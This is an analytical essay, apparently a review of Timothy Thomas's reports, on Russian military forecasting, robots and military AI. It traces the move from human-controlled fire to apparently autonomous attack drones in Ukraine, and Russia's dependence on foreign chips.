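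German, in a chapter on the invasion of Ukraine, asks whether Russia learned "the wrong lessons". Muraviev, in *Book Review*, lists errors that Russia made in Chechnya in 1994-95 and repeated in Ukraine. In both wars, Russia underestimated its opponent's will to resist, struggled to attack cities and coordinated its forces badly. The forecasters had studied American wars closely, but the war in Chechnya would have been a better guide.

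One reply is that poor execution does not refute a forecast. War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, argues that if Russia failed because of its personnel, the war is little evidence of whether modern concepts of warfare are sound. Clark's view that Russia departed from its intended way of fighting supports this. So does CSDS (2025), from a research centre in Brussels, which describes untested units that lacked the men and training for intense fighting at short notice.

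This reply works better for some forecasts than for others. The war in Ukraine did not test the claim that a side which blinds its enemy and strikes precisely will win quickly, because Russia never blinded its enemy. But a forecast of how Russia's next war would go also had to judge Russia's own army correctly. The 1975 Soviet definition of forecasting included the quality of both sides' forces, so a plan that the army could not carry out was a failure of forecasting.

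CNA found in 2025 that most Russian theorists still regard their concepts as correct, and blame Russia's failures in the war on poor planning and unexpected Western support for Ukraine. They want a larger force and better technology, so that the army can suppress enemy sensors and manoeuvre again. Russia failed to destroy Ukraine's air defences, and CNA found the theorists' thinking on that task "moribund". Clark adds that Russian command culture makes it hard to discuss lessons honestly, even though units at the front have changed their tactics a great deal.

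Muraviev is more impressed and calls Russian military thought thriving. He cites General Valery Zaluzhny, who commanded Ukraine's forces and said he had read everything Gerasimov wrote. During the failed counteroffensive of 2023, Zaluzhny asked his staff to find a Soviet general's book on breaking through fortified lines in the First World War, and he recognised his own situation in it. Zaluzhny's use of the book is a compliment to Russian military science, though more to its historical work than to its forecasts.

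NATO still has reason to take the forecasts seriously despite Russia's failures in Ukraine. CNA concludes that Russia still plans to use rapid, overwhelming force in the initial period of a war with NATO. It also warns that within five years, an army much like Russia's in 2025 might succeed if it had more limited aims elsewhere, such as in the Baltic.

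## What the forecasts say about artificial intelligence

The 2019 paper covers forecasts of future war written between 2012 and 2018, none of which discusses artificial intelligence at length. Thomas mentions AI only once, to point out that Kruglov and Yakupov left it out of their 2017 article on forecasting methods. They also left out quantum computing, which uses quantum physics to do certain calculations far faster than ordinary computers can. Thomas thought that these and other discoveries "may double forecasting difficulties". The doubling is a guess, but the worry is reasonable, because a forecaster now has to predict how AI will develop, which armies will have it, and how it will change every other weapon in the forecast.

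The remark is about only one article, but Thomas doesn't report anything about AI from the other theorists either, although several of them expected robots. Chekinov and Bogdanov included robots in the opening attack, and Gerasimov listed them among the features of a future war. Kruglov wrote in 2016 that Putin had asked for a "smart" system of military analysis and planning, but it isn't clear whether that meant AI.

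*Russia's Conduct of War*, published two years later in January, has a chapter on AI and quantum computing. Its chapter on forecasting still leaves out AI, even though the AI chapter describes a Russian proposal to use AI for forecasting. *Russian Robotics* (Thomas, 2021), published the following month, covers military robots at much greater length.

### Forecasting, command and persuasion

In a 2019 article in *Military Thought*, Ye. O. Bukharov and V. R. Polyakov reviewed the merits and faults of existing methods of prediction and recommended artificial neural networks instead. A neural network is a program that learns patterns from examples, without a person writing out the rules. According to Thomas's summary, Bukharov and Polyakov valued networks because they process data quickly, build complicated models and can handle data they were not trained on.

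The last of these advantages is doubtful when the subject is war, because a network works best on new cases that resemble the ones it learned from. It could learn to predict how many trucks will break down on a march, because an army has thousands of marches to learn from. But there have been very few great-power wars, and none between two nuclear powers with large drone forces. A network might well produce the new forecast that Kruglov wanted every three to six months, but that forecast would be no easier to check.

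Thomas says this was the only article in contemporary military journals with "artificial intelligence" in its title, but in his notes to the previous chapter he cites "Air Controller with Artificial Intelligence", which *Army Journal* published in July 2018.

Thomas's main source on military command is Major General O. V. Maslennikov, head of the Defence Ministry's information systems department. Maslennikov and three co-authors wrote in 2019 that countries which master digital technology gain an advantage over their enemies. Thomas also paraphrases them, in one sentence, as saying that making decisions is the prerogative of "machines or AI systems". It would be startling if the head of that department wanted machines to command the army, and the paraphrase is not enough to establish that he does.

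Samuel Bendett, however, finds in CNAS's *The Role of AI in Russia's Confrontation with the West* (2024) that Russian military writers expect machines to replace people eventually but want humans firmly in control for now, with AI analysing data and advising commanders. Puranen and Kukkola's *A Eurasian Paradigm of Intelligent Warfare?* (2025) compares Russian and Chinese writing from 2014 to 2024 and reaches a similar view. Chinese authors look forward to a "hybrid intelligence" of officers and machines commanding together, whereas Russians generally give AI a supporting role.

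The AI chapter also covers psychological attack, using what it calls an "interesting nonmilitary" article. In that article, published in *Russia in Global Affairs* in 2019, Darya Bazarkina and Yevgeny Pashentsev described malicious uses of AI. Some were already practical, such as faked videos that start a financial panic, or programs that keep showing people a subject until they think it important. Others were a long way off, such as media products that drive large numbers of people into depression. They also described "prognostic weapons", which would use AI to predict unrest or an election result so that someone could change the outcome to their own advantage.

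Thomas is right to call the article nonmilitary. Bazarkina and Pashentsev warned about threats to society, and he doesn't show that any Russian staff had taken up their list. He still thinks the article has implications for the psychological side of information warfare. That seems fair, since the theorists already wanted to influence an enemy's population and AI makes false material easier to produce.

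### Robots and human control

Robots take up most of what Thomas wrote about AI. In 2019 P. A. Dul'nev, who writes often on ground robots, and three co-authors divided them into three types:

- A programmed robot follows a strict program that people give it beforehand.
- An adaptive robot adjusts itself to changing conditions, using a stock of known situations.
- An intelligent robot organises its own actions in real combat, while a human supervises passively and perhaps decides how the operation should go.

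The same article describes Unikum, a system that can control ten robots at once. It assigns them roles, sends them to good positions and searches for targets, but an operator remains responsible for the attack. In another 2019 article, Dul'nev and V. V. Korablin wrote that only a human, working by remote control, was trusted to open fire. They were describing practice at the time, not a legal rule or a promise about later machines.

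Even in 2018, there were plans for a weapon that would fire without human approval. *Izvestiya*, a Russian newspaper, described an anti-tank mine on a robotic platform that would activate when it detected ground vibrations, look for a vehicle's heat and fire. Mines have always killed without human approval, but this one would also search for its target.

Dul'nev also described how robots might storm a town. Light robots and drones would scout ahead and destroy mortars and heavy machine guns. Under artillery fire, heavy robots with tank-like armour would then advance, shoot directly at the defenders and open passages through obstacles. Medium and light robots would protect them, escort remote-controlled platforms carrying explosives to their targets, and clear the objective. He acknowledged that the scouting robots could not find underground passages or map mixed minefields in detail, and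 that the robots could hardly work together because each model had its own control system.

Thomas lists robots that Russia tried in Syria, including the Uran-9, a small armoured vehicle with a cannon and anti-tank missiles, but says little about how they performed. A Defence Ministry researcher reported in 2018 that operators in Syria had repeatedly lost contact with the Uran-9. Russian authors had already complained in 2015 that ground robots ran out of power quickly and worked only within line of sight of the operator. Thomas suggests that the ministry may since have fixed many such faults because it had created new research organisations, but their creation isn't evidence that they succeeded.

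This makes his greatest worry look premature. At the start of the robotics report, he writes that robots may be becoming so advanced "that humans are losing command and control over them". A few pages later he says that full autonomy is a goal that Russian robots have not yet reached. The fear comes largely from Western journalism, including an article in *The Economist* about an AI command system that lines up missile strikes on aircraft carriers and air bases too fast for diplomacy. Russian robots in 2021 were more likely to stop responding than to take over, though the concern is a serious one about what any major power might build.

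Thomas has better grounds for doubting that Russia will keep its use of robots limited. Russian military leaders say they have ways to keep control and will use robots only in limited situations. Yet Russia opposes an international ban on autonomous weapons, and in 2019 experts at a Defence Ministry institute suggested giving robots systems that could make decisions about using weapons. Thomas calls this "a dangerous step". In the same year, N. A. Rudianov and V. S. Khrushchev listed the advantages of autonomous ground robots in *Military Thought*, starting with better resistance to jamming, then longer range and fewer operator mistakes. An army that expects heavy jamming has a strong reason to remove the operator, even if its leaders say they will limit the use of robots.

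The law is a further difficulty, because an attack has to be militarily necessary and the harm it does to civilians must not be excessive compared with the military advantage. Thomas asks whether software could make that judgement and explain it afterwards. He also cites a 2018 article from the Russian International Affairs Council, a Moscow think tank, which warned that a machine that learns from experience may do things its makers never intended, making it hard to say who is responsible. He wonders whether liability would matter if such a machine destroyed a capital city. Liability would matter more before such a disaster than after it, because a commander who knows he will be held responsible for a weapon has a reason to test it.

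### Evidence of commitment

Thomas concludes in the January report that Russia is seriously committed to these technologies. His evidence is mostly about intentions:

- In September 2017 Putin said that whoever leads in AI "will become the ruler of the world". He was speaking to schoolchildren, and the sentence set no budget or task for the armed forces.
- The ERA Technopolis, a military research centre on the Black Sea, opened in September 2018 with more than 40 laboratories. AI was not among its first eight fields of research. It was one of six planned additions, which *Army Journal* reported in August 2020 as new that year.
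- The national AI strategy of October 2019 singled out the economy, along with self-contained robots and intelligent logistics. Puranen and Kukkola note that Russia at first treated AI as a scientific and economic matter, and that Putin called it a military priority in 2020.

Thomas gives only a sentence and a footnote to a stronger piece of evidence. In 2020 the Defence Ministry began a project called Kashtan to develop and train neural networks for a new generation of weapons. The project had a definite product, but it was small. The headline in Thomas's footnote gives its price as 390 million roubles, or about five million dollars.

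The journals published little on AI when Thomas was writing, even if he undercounted the titles. They soon published more, and between January and June 2021 *Military Thought* ran at least four articles with AI in their titles. One was by General Burenok, who drew the 2009 diagram of "retaliatory actions". Fink (2021) reviewed his article in *Russian Thinking on the Role of AI in Future Warfare*, written for the NATO Defense College. She found plenty of breathless Russian reporting about AI weapons but still very little serious analysis, and considered Burenok an exception.

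Burenok complained that Russian journalists and military writers called almost anything with simple programmed commands AI. He kept the word for systems that learn, adapt and make decisions with incomplete information. By that standard, a gun that loads and aims itself is automated but not intelligent. The distinction is a useful warning for readers of Thomas's robotics report, which repeats many press descriptions of "AI-equipped" machines.

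He thought AI would be easier to build into weapons than into command, because a weapon has a narrower task. Situations in combat do not repeat themselves, so nobody can write algorithms for all of them. He nevertheless included forecasting among AI's uses, covering the political situation, the enemy's likely actions and the character of the fighting. Then he set out five unsolved problems:

1. Collecting knowledge about world politics and putting it into a form a computer can use.
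2. Modelling how people reason about combat from mixed information.
3. Letting people and machines communicate in ordinary language, even in danger.
4. Planning and controlling operations with data from many kinds of source.
5. Teaching a system to go on learning while it works.

Large language models have since made much progress on the third problem, faster than a reader of the article would have expected. The first problem is still a serious obstacle to Bukharov and Polyakov's proposal, because a government's secret intentions are not in the data. At least one senior Russian theorist, Burenok, shared Thomas's concern about control. He warned that letting a machine plan its own behaviour and change its own algorithms was a "very risky path".

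Agreement between Russian authors can be misleading. Maslennikov wrote in 2019 that a working quantum computer would break an enemy's military codes almost instantly and might help design weapons, materials and strategies. Burenok makes the same predictions in nearly the same words. These forecasts may not be independent, since one author may have borrowed from the other, or both from a third.

Puranen and Kukkola had far more material to read, and found seven assumptions that Russian writers share about AI, including that it will improve command, fill the battlefield with robots and help win information superiority. Most of these assumptions attach AI to ideas that Russian theorists already held. Chatham House likewise finds that Russia gives priority to AI that can disable an enemy's command and communications, a capability that electronic warfare officers had wanted long before. The Chinese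 authors were bolder and expected AI to change how armies are organised.

Some Russian writers claimed that AI could make weapons five to fifteen times as effective. Numbers like these can badly distort a calculation of the correlation of forces, because a planner who multiplies the value of his drones by five gets a very different result from one who multiplies it by fifteen, and neither has evidence for his choice. Others were more cautious and thought autonomous combat robots would take 10 to 15 years to develop.

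### Russian military AI in 2025 and 2026

The robotics report includes S. Popov's 2017 prediction in *Army Journal* that robots should make up 30 per cent of the army's weapons and equipment by 2025. A Chinese author gave the same figure for Russia in 2023, according to Puranen and Kukkola, though he may have taken it from Russian sources.

Whether Popov was right depends on what counts as a robot. His own definition included machines that a person operates from a control panel, so it covers most drones. A US Army report, *Russia Benefitting in Ukraine War From AI Collaboration With U.S. Adversaries* (2025), cites an estimate that Russia made up to two million small drones in 2025 with Chinese parts and designs. If each drone counts as one item, Russia probably passed 30 per cent easily, though with cheap drones that soldiers steer by hand rather than the robot army the journals had described.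 Dul'nev and his co-authors defined a robot in 2019 as a machine that works independently of people, and by that definition Russia fell far short of 30 per cent. The ground robots that the journals discuss at length were still in testing, according to the same US Army report.

The US Army report calls Russia's use of AI weapons in Ukraine "varied, but insufficient". On the battlefield, Russia has used AI mainly to analyse data. It has also put AI into drones to help them recognise targets, with mixed results. In June 2025, the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* described both sides as racing to develop such drones but having difficulty. The Lancet-3, a Russian attack drone, had a mode for locking on to a target by itself. In footage from January 2024, one locked on to an armoured vehicle but turned away at the last moment. Both armies put more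 effort into fibre-optic drones, which leave the decision with a person. The institute presents this as a turn away from machine learning.

Autonomy has advanced since then. The first confirmed use of a Shahed long-range drone with a camera and an AI module was in June 2025, according to *How Russia's approach to using AI in the war against Ukraine*, published by the Ukrainian news outlet Frontliner. In 2026 Russia unveiled the Geran-4, which reportedly finds and strikes targets on its own.

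The most important case is the V2U, a small attack drone. In April 2026 CSIS, a Washington think tank, concluded that Russia had likely used a fully autonomous system in combat. According to CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, Ukrainian technicians who examined captured V2Us found a computer powerful enough to recognise targets and make decisions, but no equipment through which an operator could control the drone. Together these findings are good evidence of autonomy, though the missing radio alone would prove little, since a drone can fly to fixed coordinates without one. CSIS adds that Russia has continued to develop the drone's use even though it has caused civilian casualties.

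If that is right, the practice Dul'nev and Korablin described in 2019, in which only a human could open fire, had ended within about six years. Thomas was right to doubt that Russia would accept limits. He had feared that it would lose control of a machine that had become too clever, but it instead built a drone without a link to an operator, most likely because Ukraine would have jammed the link. Resistance to jamming was the first advantage on Rudianov and Khrushchev's list.

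Progress in command systems is harder to judge from outside. In April 2025 Putin called for more Russian AI in automated command and said that whoever mastered it first would have an advantage in combat. CSIS's *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare* reports that the armed forces began that year to collect drone video, data on operators' actions and the results of strikes. They use this material to assess pilots and train AI models. Drone strikes suit machine learning much better than forecasts of war do, because there are many of them and the army soon learns whether each one hit.

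The main weakness of Russian military AI is its dependence on foreign technology. CSIS finds that it relies heavily on civilian software and on open-weight models, which developers publish for anyone to download. Jamestown Foundation's *Kremlin Adapting Western Chips for Military AI* puts Russia three to five years behind the United States and China, and says the country uses smuggled hardware to narrow the gap. In December 2025 a Russian company announced what it called the country's most powerful AI platform. It runs on Intel processors and takes up to 20 Nvidia accelerators, chips that sanctions ban from export to Russia. Russian industry hopes to master 28-nanometre chips, a technology from 2011, by 2030, while the leaders in AI already use 3-nanometre ones.

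RAND's *Russia's Asymmetric Response to 21st Century Strategic Competition* describes a growing belief among Russian strategists that AI and robots could be a cheap answer to expensive Western weapons. Cheap drones have partly confirmed this, but Russia can build them only while it can get foreign parts. Thomas cites a 2018 Russian article that reported at least 600 drone failures under warranty in five years, said that up to 80 per cent of drone components came from abroad, and called for Russian substitutes. Seven years later, Russia's AI-powered V2U drone was flying with a Chinese-built computer and an American-designed Nvidia processor, according to Ukrainian intelligence findings reported in Defence Blog's *Ukraine finds NVIDIA, Sony parts in Russian AI-powered drone*.
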